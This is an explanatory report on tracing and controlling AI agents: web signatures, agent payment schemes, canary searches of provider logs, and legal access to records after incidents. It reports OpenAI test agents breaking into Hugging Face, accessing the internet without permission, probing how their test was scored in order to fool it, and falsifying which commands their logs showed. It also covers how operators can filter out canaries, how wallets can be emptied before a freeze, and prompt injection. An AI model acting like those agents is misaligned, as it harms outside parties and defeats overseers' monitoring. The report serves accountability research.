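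The two pharmacies could still link a customer's accounts by comparing email addresses, which both probably have. Cloudflare could technically link accounts across all participating sites, even if it doesn't intend to, because it handles the usernames in readable form and generates the identifiers. Its documentation describes the process as both hashing and encrypting, and the difference matters because whoever holds the key can reverse encryption.

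An identifier that stays the same everywhere would be much easier to link. Fortune (2026) describes an identity service, launched with Cloudflare's wallets for agents, that gives a user a permanent web address to show to merchants. The user can choose a pseudonym, but two merchants that received the same address could still match their records. Flanagan worries especially about this kind of matching, because an agent's requests can reveal a person's purpose and limits as well as the pages they visited. A search for flights shows that somebody may travel, but instructions to an agent could also reveal that the person has a medical condition and is planning a secret job interview.

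### Agents without a signature

Operators don't have to sign their agents' requests, and the scheme suits some agents poorly. Cloudflare's November paper deals mainly with agents on remote platforms, and treats those on a user's own device, such as OpenClaw, separately. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that a website may be unable to tell an agent working inside a customer's own browser from the customer. The agent uses the same network address and login, and the browser doesn't add a signature.

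A self-hosted agent could sign its requests, but its user would have to set this up. The developer of a free program can't include a shared private key, because anyone who downloaded the program could copy it. Each user would need their own key pair and somewhere on the web to publish the public key. That would harm their privacy, because signatures tied to a personal domain would point to the same person on every website, while a signature from OpenAI could come from any of a huge number of customers.

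Many users therefore have good reasons not to sign. Cloudflare accepts that personal assistants, like people, may need anonymity. For these assistants, it favours anonymous tokens, which prove something about a visitor's past behaviour without revealing who the visitor is.

A missing signature is very weak evidence of bad intent, mainly because people's browsers don't sign either. Suppose a pharmacy receives 10,000 orders in a month: 9,000 from people, 500 from agents that sign and 500 from agents that don't. One of the orders from the unsigned agents includes a forged prescription. If the pharmacy sets aside the signed orders, it still has 9,500 to examine, and the chance that any one of them is the forgery rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,500.

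If the pharmacy could also recognise every agent, it would have 500 unsigned agents to examine, 499 of them innocent. But to recognise unsigned agents, it would have to go back to fingerprints and timing, which are least reliable against someone trying to look like an ordinary customer. A forger could also use a platform that signs, which would put his order among those the pharmacy had set aside.

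Loosemore recommends that services check signatures where they exist and also limit what any visitor can do, with spending caps, an extra confirmation before unusual actions, and a way to undo them. For example, a pharmacy could confirm every opioid prescription with the doctor named on it, which would catch a forgery without the pharmacy needing to know whether a person or an agent sent it.

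## What do payment systems learn about agents, and what can they block?

An agent that buys something will usually pay by card or with a stablecoin. Card companies know who their customers are and keep payments private, whereas anyone can look up a stablecoin payment but will see account codes instead of names.

### Paying by card

Suppose the woman's agent reorders her antidepressant with her ordinary card number:

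1. The agent enters the card details on the pharmacy's checkout page.
2. The pharmacy sends the details and the total to its payment processor, a company that handles card payments for shops.
3. The processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card.
4. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds.
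5. The pharmacy receives the money a day or more later.

| Party | User | Agent | Merchant | Amount | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Name and address | Only if the agent identifies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment processor | Card number, often a name | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Card network | Card number | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Issuing bank | Full identity | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

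The bank can't tell whether the woman or her agent paid, but it may still react to the agent's behaviour. Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that agents' payments often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. A bank might decline a legitimate order because it came from a data centre instead of the woman's phone.

### Paying with a stablecoin

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web page or online service as part of an ordinary request. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a little-used code in the web's basic protocol. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it with around 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

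Suppose the woman's agent pays five cents for an article on whether her antidepressant is safe to take with a certain painkiller:

1. The agent requests the article, and the website replies with the 402 code, a price and the address of its wallet (the account that will receive the money).
2. The agent's wallet software signs a payment with its private key, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
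3. The website asks a facilitator, an outside company that deals with the blockchain on its behalf, to check the payment.
4. The website sends the article, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, a shared public ledger that keeps it permanently.

| Party | User | Agent | Merchant | Amount | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Wallet address | Only if the agent identifies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
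| Facilitator | Wallet address | No | Wallet address, probably the name | Yes | Possibly, if the payment data includes the page's address |
| Anyone who reads the blockchain | Wallet address | No | Wallet address | Yes | No |
| Exchange that sold the coins | Usually full identity | No | Wallet address, from the blockchain | Yes, from the blockchain | No |

According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the buyer needs only a wallet, with no account or password at the website. The woman can therefore read the article without giving her name. But if somebody later connects the wallet to her, perhaps because she also used it to pay for a delivery to her home, they can see every payment made from it.

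Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes a variant that doesn't need a blockchain. The website accepts a signed promise to pay and later bills the agent in batches, through ordinary payment systems or in stablecoins. The delay leaves time for disputes and keeps the detailed records in companies' logs instead of on a public ledger.

### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

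Visa and Mastercard want merchants and banks to be able to recognise agents. Both companies' schemes build on Web Bot Auth signatures.

According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows the merchant that Visa has approved the agent. The agent can also send a statement of intent to look up or buy a specific product, information on whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and payment details, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. A merchant could therefore learn more about a customer than it would from a guest checkout.

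Visa also vets the companies behind agents. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes replacing the card number with a token that only an authorised agent can use. Mastercard Agent Pay has similar tokens. Eco, a stablecoin company, says Mastercard ties each token to a specific agent and limits that agent's spending per session and per merchant. Eco reports that the scheme reached all US Mastercard cardholders in November 2025.

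These tokens supply the information missing from the "Agent" column of the card table. A bank that issues a separate token for each agent can recognise that agent's payments and cancel its token without cancelling the card. But if a forger gives his self-hosted agent an ordinary card number, the bank sees an ordinary online purchase.

### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and its development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. AP2 records what the user agreed to more thoroughly than the other schemes do.

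As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, the user approves a "mandate" on a screen that no language model controls, so the agent can't give consent on the user's behalf. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent can buy things while the user is away. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the available limits. For the monthly antidepressant, the woman might sign something like this, shown here in simplified form:

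```
Type:        open payment mandate
Payee:       pharmacy.example
Frequency:   monthly, at most 12 times
Budget:      240.00 USD in total
Agent key:   7MAQoKtK...
Expires:     5 December 2027
```

Each month the agent assembles an order, and the pharmacy signs a description of it. The agent then signs two closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the relevant parts of the open ones. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the pharmacy. The payment mandate goes to the company that holds the woman's card details, to the payment processor and sometimes to the card network. It shows the pharmacy, the amount and the card, but includes the order only as a hash.

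A hash alone would hide the medicine poorly, because a company could hash likely orders and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring a random element in the pharmacy's signature, which is part of the hashed text. In a dispute, the hash links the two mandates, which together show what the woman allowed and what each company saw.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. It assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or elsewhere takes control of an agent. A hijacked agent might still make a bad purchase within the mandate's limits, but the companies checking the mandate should refuse anything outside them.

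This protects users from their agents but does much less to protect other people from users. The man with the forged opioid prescription can sign a valid mandate for each of the forty pharmacies, because a mandate proves only that he wanted the drugs. The mandate might help investigators afterwards if he signed it with a credential from his bank.

Cancelling a mandate could also be difficult. AP2 recommends short expiry dates and relies mainly on the agent's software to let the user see and manage active mandates. That works if the woman changes her mind, but if the software itself has gone wrong, she would have to ask her bank or wallet company to stop the payments.

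The table compares the four schemes. They can work together: AP2 includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402.

| Scheme | What identifies the agent | Record of the user's consent | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature from an agent Visa has approved | The agent's signed statement of what it intends to do | Visa, by withdrawing approval; the bank, by refusing payment |
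| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration with Mastercard and a token tied to the agent | The token and its spending limits | Mastercard or the bank, by cancelling the token |
| AP2 | A key named in the open mandate, with no vetting of the agent | Signed mandates and receipts | The user, through the agent's software; the company holding the card details, by refusing payment |
| x402 | At minimum, a wallet address | The wallet's signature on each payment | Whoever controls the wallet; the stablecoin's issuer |

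### Cloudflare Wallets

On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare announced a wallet that would let agents make payments through x402. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper says a person or company puts money into an Account Wallet, then creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent. The owner can set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment size. If an agent reaches its limit, a person can review the spending and approve more.

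The permanent web address that Cloudflare launched with the wallets also serves as a readable name for an agent, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay for a company's research agent. Using it is optional, but Papper compares unidentified agents to people using VPNs, who "need to prove themselves more" even though they aren't necessarily untrustworthy. If enough merchants agree, users who want their agents to work smoothly may have little choice but to identify them.

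Almost none of this was available at launch. Customers could reserve a name but not yet hold or spend money. InfoQ reports that one person found that someone else had already taken their company's name and several variants, and complained that Cloudflare had not checked who owned the matching web domain. A name therefore shows which Cloudflare account an agent belongs to, but doesn't prove that the account belongs to the company in the name.

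InfoQ's main criticism is that the spending limits can't express a rule about several payments together, such as "don't pay two suppliers for the same thing within an hour". Each limit compares the current payment with a fixed number or list. Simultaneous payments could also exceed the allowance. If an agent with a $10 allowance sends five $4 payments at once and the system checks all five before subtracting any of them, it will approve $20. Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle this.

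AP2 goes somewhat further, since its budget covers all payments under one mandate and it can require a minimum time between them. But it can't stop one user from signing forty separate mandates. Cloudflare's limits have a similar weakness, because the wallet's owner sets them, so a forger can approve all forty pharmacies.

Cloudflare would be better placed than a card network to notice the forty orders. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that each paid interaction will leave a receipt, so that a publisher can prove which agent fetched which page. If the website also uses Cloudflare's CDN, a single company could handle the user's account, the payment and the content of the request, information that the card system normally divides between the bank and the shop. Roberts (2026) writes in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*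 that users will fund their wallets by bank transfer, which would tie most wallets to a real identity.

### Who can block a payment, and how quickly

| Action | Who can take it | Speed | Effect on payments already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a card payment | Bank, network or processor | Seconds | None |
| Cancel a card or an agent's token | Bank or network | In time for the next payment | None |
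| Reverse a card payment | Bank, usually after the cardholder complains | Weeks or months | May return the money |
| Lower a wallet's limit | Owner of the wallet | In time for the next payment | None |
| Freeze stablecoins | Issuer of the stablecoin | Minutes to months | Traps coins that are still in the frozen wallet |

Banks can act very quickly once they know which payment to stop. They already decide on each card payment separately, at any hour. Identifying that payment is harder. If the forger tries to make forty pharmacy payments in a day with one card, his bank might become suspicious and block the card after the third. If he uses forty stolen cards from different banks, each bank sees only one payment to a pharmacy.

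Card payments can also be reversed, and cardholders generally have about four months to dispute one. This helps cardholders when their agent buys the wrong thing or a fraudster uses their card. It doesn't help much with the opioids, because reversing the payment takes money from the pharmacy and leaves the forger with the drugs.

Nobody can reverse a stablecoin payment once the blockchain has recorded it, unless the recipient agrees to send the money back. But a stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze a wallet, which stops its owner from moving any of that issuer's coins. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million in wallets that it linked to a human-trafficking group in Southeast Asia that ran romance scams. The freeze followed a months-long investigation involving the exchange OKX and the US Department of Justice. In June 2025 the department applied to a court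 to confiscate the money.

Criminals can sometimes move their money even after a stablecoin issuer has decided to freeze it. Tether's freezes needed two approvals, and the first was visible on the blockchain. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2025 that wallet owners had moved about $78 million out between the two approvals. An agent could watch for the first approval and empty its wallet before the second. It could also exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

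Blocking payments doesn't switch an agent off. An agent whose card stops working can keep running on a server its user has paid for through the end of the month, and for longer on the user's own computer. The block also doesn't show whether copies of the agent are using other accounts.

### Harmful acts that need no payment

An agent can do many kinds of harm without buying anything. It can send threats or phishing messages from a free e-mail account, publish someone's private information, or spread false stories on social media. It can also break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't need to pay for a server.

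Payment companies can still help when the agent is trying to make money. In a romance scam or an extortion attempt, the victim makes the payment, so the victim's bank may be able to stop it, and the recipient's bank or the stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the proceeds. To do this, they need to recognise a suspicious payment or account, and it makes little difference whether a person or an agent wrote the messages.

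## How can a harmful act be traced to the agent's operator?

Web and payment records can show that somebody did something harmful without showing whose agent it was. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what each had recorded with what each knew.

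### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to the security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | After an outage, staff find that someone has tampered with an internal server, and take it offline |
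| 9–13 July | Its systems log the attack, and it cuts the attackers off on 13 July | Its systems store the agents' messages and transcripts, but nobody connects them to an attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack and says it doesn't know which model was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Investigates a new alert and begins stopping the test, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face |
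| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face about them |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models carried out the attack |

OpenAI recognised its own agents almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

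By then, a week had passed since the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, and the two companies had been in contact for at least three days. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name, and therefore whether the companies could have made the connection when they first spoke.

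Hugging Face had an unusually good record of the attack. It reconstructed 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. Much of this record came from the code sandbox from which the agents had been working, an isolated machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with its own.

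Both companies began stopping the agents before anyone had finished tracing the attack to its source. After making the connection, OpenAI blocked the test completely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

*Who Owns This Agent?* uses the incident to illustrate a general problem. The victim of an attack sees the harmful actions and the accounts and network addresses they came from, while intermediaries see parts of the route. The model provider has a log that identifies the responsible account, but doesn't know which of its many simultaneous sessions to check. Human hackers are hard to trace for the same reason, but agents act faster and can cause harm that no operator intended.

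### What the first accounts missed

Early accounts of the attack on Hugging Face described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents working through one sandbox probably looked much like a single attacker.

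The investigators also revised Hugging Face's inference that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. Only the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI had, could show this.

Other facts came out gradually. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had accessed four more public services. The 27 June alert became widely known only when OpenAI's technical report came out in late August. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) notes that an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month before that alert.

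The transcripts were not completely reliable. METR found signs in at least 96 of about 1,300 that an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. A provider's log might therefore identify the right account but misrepresent what the agent did.

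METR's review had limits too. OpenAI chose the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Even with the operator's help, producing a full account of what 700 agents did took weeks.

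### Searching for a planted signal

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a faster way to connect a victim's observation with the model provider's log. Somebody places a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The agent has to send what it reads to its model before it can decide what to do next, so the canary ends up in the provider's log, next to the account that paid for the call.

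Suppose the man with the forged opioid prescription has a self-hosted agent that uses a commercial provider's model. It has ordered from ten pharmacies so far, and one of them reports a forgery. The protocol would then have four steps:

1. **Plant the canary.** An authority, meaning an organisation with permission to request searches, works out which pharmacies the agent will probably visit next. It has them show an invented reference such as RX-93KT-0582 on the order page.
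2. **Send the request.** When the agent opens one of these pages, the authority notes the time. It sends the reference and a narrow time window to every participating model provider.
3. **Search the logs.** Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window for the reference.
4. **Return the result.** The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for investigation or legal action.

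The authority could be a police force, a website's abuse team or another accountable body. The conditions under which it may learn a name are a separate legal question. The authority never sees the sessions that don't match. Ordinary users don't have to register their agents or attach an identity to their requests, so the woman reordering her antidepressant would remain anonymous to everyone who didn't already know her. But her provider would have to keep a searchable log of her agent's activity, at least for a while.

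Planting a canary is easiest when the agent accepts messages or phone calls, since the authority can contact it directly. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go. This may be easy for an agent that harasses one person or works through a company's staff list, but much harder for one that picks pharmacies at random. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

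Any long string that the agent has read can serve as a canary, even if the authority didn't plant it, as long as nobody else's session contains it during the same period. Investigators could therefore search for material from a past attack if they know roughly when the agent read it.

The protocol does not require the operator's cooperation, even if the operator controls every part of the agent except the model. It requires an honest provider that keeps each search secret from the operator and stores the text of each call with its time and account. It therefore would not work for customers with zero data retention, unless their provider kept some searchable trace of their calls.

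### When the operator tries to hide

An operator who knows about canaries can put a filter between the agent and the model. If the filter rewords every page and deletes anything that looks like a reference number, an exact search for a canary will fail.

*Who Owns This Agent?* therefore proposes "semantic" canaries for hostile operators, which are features of the content such as its topic, a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. A classifier at the provider can recognise an angry caller no matter how the filter rewrites the sentence. Many callers are angry, so one such feature is not enough to identify the operator. The authority picks a secret combination of features from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

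In the paper's tests on conversations, the list had 30 features. With one of the settings, the authority picked five, and a session counted as a match if the classifier found at least three of them. To escape, the operator had to remove three of the five without knowing which they were. If he removes a fixed set of *s* features from everything the agent reads, his chance of escaping is:

```
sum, for j = k − m + 1 to k, of:
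C(s, j) × C(n − s, k − j) / C(n, k)
```

Here *n* is the length of the list (30), *k* the number of features picked (5) and *m* the number needed for a match (3). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. He has a 19% chance of escaping if he removes 10 features, 50% if he removes 15, and 81% if he removes 20. He has to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

This calculation assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes and that each removal works. It also doesn't measure how much the removals impair the agent. The protocol's security depends on that impairment, so the features are supposed to carry information the agent needs. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is angry or frightened will be worse at manipulating people.

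### What the experiments found

The researchers tested three kinds of agent. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial chats of twelve turns each. For web browsing, they marked 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they gave a small language model fifteen practice websites with deliberate security flaws.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random code in the practice websites' responses. Ordinary software sometimes lost codes, for instance when another language model summarised a page first, but the eight most durable codes each survived more than 60% of the time.

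Results for semantic canaries were more mixed. The table shows how often the search found marked sessions when the authority picked five features. The search required three matching features for conversations and four for web pages and hacking sessions.

| Agent's activity | No evasion | Filter rephrases everything | Filter knows the list and rewrites each feature | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
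|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Simple rephrasing did little to help the operator evade the search. Targeted rewriting was very effective in conversations, which express each feature in only a few places, but barely worked on web pages, which repeat their subject in headings, menus and text. When the authority picked nine features instead of five, the search still found 84.7% of rewritten conversations. The rewriting also made messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which would make it harder for an agent to collect bank details.

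An operator could also drop every suspicious-looking input, but the features are common in ordinary content. At settings where the provider's search wrongly matched fewer than 1% of unmarked sessions, the operator had to discard 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages. A fraud agent that did this would ignore most of the people it was trying to defraud, so it wouldn't be very useful.

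Filtering also reduced the performance of hacking agents. In the tests with exact codes, the agent solved 46% of its challenges without a filter, 27% with a filter that removed tracking codes in general, and 9% with one that specifically targeted canaries. But the filter was another copy of the same small model. A more capable one might remove the canaries and leave more of the useful content intact, so these figures may overstate how much evasion reduces an agent's performance.

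False matches are a serious problem for the semantic search. If 100,000 sessions were active at a provider during the time window, a search at the error rates in the table would wrongly match about 1,500 of them if they were conversations, or 10,600 if they were web browsing. A stricter setting for conversations, with nine features and at least six matches, would reduce the 1,500 to about 200, but it would miss about a fifth of the marked sessions even without evasion. A second search with a new combination could shorten the list further if the agent came back and the errors fell on different accounts.

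The researchers describe the output as a list that a provider's staff should review before taking action. An exact code is much safer to act on, since a long random string will almost never turn up in an innocent session. The strongest evidence is therefore available against operators who aren't hiding, such as a company whose agent has gone wrong.

The detection rates are also somewhat uncertain. Marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not check how much this extra text helped the classifier. The hacking error rate is based on only 150 sessions. Nobody has yet tried the protocol on a large provider's real logs, where conversations are more varied than artificial chats.

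### Two other ways to trace an agent

An agent could instead attach a permanent identifier, such as a Web Bot Auth signature, to every request, or investigators could trace its network addresses. The pharmacy's log records the address the order came from and the time, and the company that owns the address can look up which customer was using it then. If the forger's server also sent its prompts to the model provider from that address, the provider might find his account by looking up the same address and time.

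| Method | What must exist beforehand | What outsiders learn about ordinary users | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Operators that mark every request, and websites that check | An operator's or user's identity, on every request | The harmful agent leaves the mark off |
| Times and network addresses | Logs at each company along the route | An address, on every request | The agent uses a proxy or another victim's machine |
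| Canary search | Searchable logs at the model provider | Nothing new | The agent doesn't read the canary, the filter removes it, or no provider has a log |

A watermark in the agent's text could show which company's model wrote a message, but thousands of customers use the same model. To find the account, the provider would still need something it can search for in its own records.

*Who Owns This Agent?* accepts that ordinary investigation can trace an individual incident, but argues that it will take too long if agents cause many more incidents, because each case requires several organisations to find, share and compare records. It cites the US database of software vulnerabilities, where staff processed 45% more entries in 2025 than in any earlier year and still fell further behind. The comparison shows how manual work can be overwhelmed, but it isn't evidence about how many agents will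 need tracing.

### What each method might have changed in July 2026

The answers here are inference, since nobody used these methods in a planned way during the incident.

Permanent identifiers would probably have made no difference. OpenAI didn't intend the test agents to contact outside websites, so it had little reason to give them signatures. Their requests also reached Hugging Face from a Modal customer's sandbox, and an identifier attached at OpenAI might have been lost along the way. Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned requests, but that would also have blocked most of its legitimate users.

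Following network addresses might have identified OpenAI several days sooner. The addresses led first to the sandbox, whose owner was another victim. The agents had also sent traffic through public web services, so investigators might have needed those companies' logs too. But Hugging Face had already retrieved logs from the sandbox, and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had that name by 16 July, it could have asked OpenAI directly and confirmed that it was the operator four days earlier.

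A canary search might have been faster still. Hugging Face could have used the stolen credentials as canaries, because they were long, unique strings. The agents had shared some of them in messages to one another, so the exact text had probably reached the model. Hugging Face had also revoked the credentials, so they were fairly safe to send to several AI companies. Hugging Face and OpenAI did, in effect, find each other through a string in both companies' records, but only because OpenAI happened to ask about it.

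If a procedure had been established, Hugging Face could have sent a request to the main providers soon after it cut off the agents on 13 July, and might have had an answer within a day or two. That assumes OpenAI would have searched its own research systems, which a provider might not think to do because the protocol is designed for customer accounts.

An answer on 14 or 15 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It might still have prevented some of the damage at OpenAI, where agents broke further into the company's systems on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets. But it would have led OpenAI to only one session at first, so staff would still have had to find the other agents involved.

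### When there is no model provider

A canary search can't trace an agent whose model runs on its user's own machines. The agent still reads the canary, but the only log containing it belongs to the person under investigation. *Who Owns This Agent?* excludes these agents from its protocol.

The exclusion covers fewer agents than it may seem to. Many people who use open-weight models pay a company to run them, and that company can search its logs just as OpenAI could. Criminals also use commercial models because these models are convenient and capable. The paper cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone hacker who used Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government bodies.

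Hugging Face's investigation of an attack by AI agents suggests that model providers may not always have logs that help trace an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. An attacker with similar hardware could use such a model without leaving a log at any provider. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know whether the agents were using a commercial model or an open-weight one.

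If the forger used a local model, investigators would need other records of his agent's activity. A rented server would lead them to a compute provider and perhaps to a real name, and his payments might lead to a bank. If he ran everything at home through a proxy and paid with stolen cards, they might not be able to trace him through either a compute provider or a bank.

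## Who may open the records after an incident, and on what conditions?

Under incident-triggered access, companies store records that an investigator might need, but nobody may read them until a specified incident justifies opening some of them. US and European law already cover parts of this procedure, though legislators did not write those laws with AI agents in mind.

### Seven steps

| Step | What the designers must decide | How it can fail |
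|---|---|---|
| Define the trigger | What counts as an incident, and who can declare one | A loose definition lets almost any complaint open records |
| Preserve the records | Which companies must keep what, and for how long | The records expire before anyone asks, or repeated extensions turn into permanent storage |
| Request them | Who may ask, and how companies check who is asking | An impostor poses as the police |
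| Get independent approval | Whether a judge, a prosecutor or somebody else decides, and whether before or after disclosure | The approver signs everything, or doesn't understand the technology |
| Disclose the minimum | How much detail to hand over, and about how many people | The company hands over innocent people's records |
| Notify those affected | When they find out | An early warning lets a culprit destroy evidence, while a long delay stops an innocent person from complaining |
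| Audit the use | Who checks the requests afterwards, and what the public learns | The auditor sees only some of the requests |

It is difficult to define which events should allow the records to be opened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard".

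Investigators can learn from hazards, much as aviation authorities learn from near misses. But if a hazard were enough to reveal a user's name, almost any mistake by an agent could identify its user. For example, the woman's agent might accidentally order a double supply of her antidepressant, which would count as a hazard because it could plausibly harm her health.

A forged prescription is an easier case, because the doctor named on it can confirm the incident without anyone opening another customer's records.

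### How much to disclose

Chan and colleagues describe access on two scales, granularity and quantity. Granularity is how detailed the records are. They can be aggregated into totals, de-identified by removing names, or identifiable. Quantity is how many records an investigator gets, which might be all of them, the results of an approved search, or only particular records named in advance. The table shows what each combination could mean for orders that agents place at pharmacies.

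| | All records | Results of an approved search | Named records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregated** | Total orders by agents last month | Total opioid orders through one agent service | Total spending on one card |
| **De-identified** | Every order, with a code in place of each name | Every opioid order, with codes | One order and the agent's transcript, without the name |
| **Identifiable** | Every customer's name and orders | The name of everyone who ordered opioids | The name and orders of the customer who sent a particular forgery |

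Chan and colleagues argue that investigators should get the least detail and the fewest records that will serve a legitimate purpose. An investigator who wants a particular user's identity should have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both.

Aggregated records are the safest to share routinely. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Companies can also add small random errors to totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that the totals reveal very little about any one person. Totals might show that agents are ordering more opioids, but they wouldn't identify the forger.

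Regulators sometimes need names even when they have no specific suspect. Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information about traders above a certain size to add up each trader's activity across accounts and brokers. The forger's forty orders present a similar problem. But large traders are a small group of professionals, whereas a system like this for prescriptions would identify every patient who takes opioids.

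### What investigators need to know

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to work out why an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a vague instruction or a web page containing a prompt injection. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent made in handling the task, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request.

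To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues address their recommendations to developers and operators. Intermediaries would probably hold only some of the same information:

| Information | What it could explain | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Whether the user asked for the harm | Operator, model provider |
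| The model's written reasoning | Whether the agent misunderstood its task | Operator, model provider |
| Pages and messages the agent read | Whether hidden text took control of it | Operator, model provider; the website or CDN, if it kept a copy |
| Actions and errors on a website, including the contents of the basket | What the agent did, and whether a fault on the site misled it | Website, and partly the CDN |
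| Logs from the agent's control program | Whether the software around the model failed | Operator; for a self-hosted agent, the user's disk, which may be at a compute provider |
| Model version and recent changes | Whether an update caused the problem | Model developer |

Intermediaries can therefore help establish what an agent did, but they usually can't explain why. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, let an attacker make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public reports described the attack but left out the details that would show why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues say that to explain this, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and a record of changes to Microsoft's defences. A company that only carried the email would have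 had, at most, the email itself.

Even complete logs can mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

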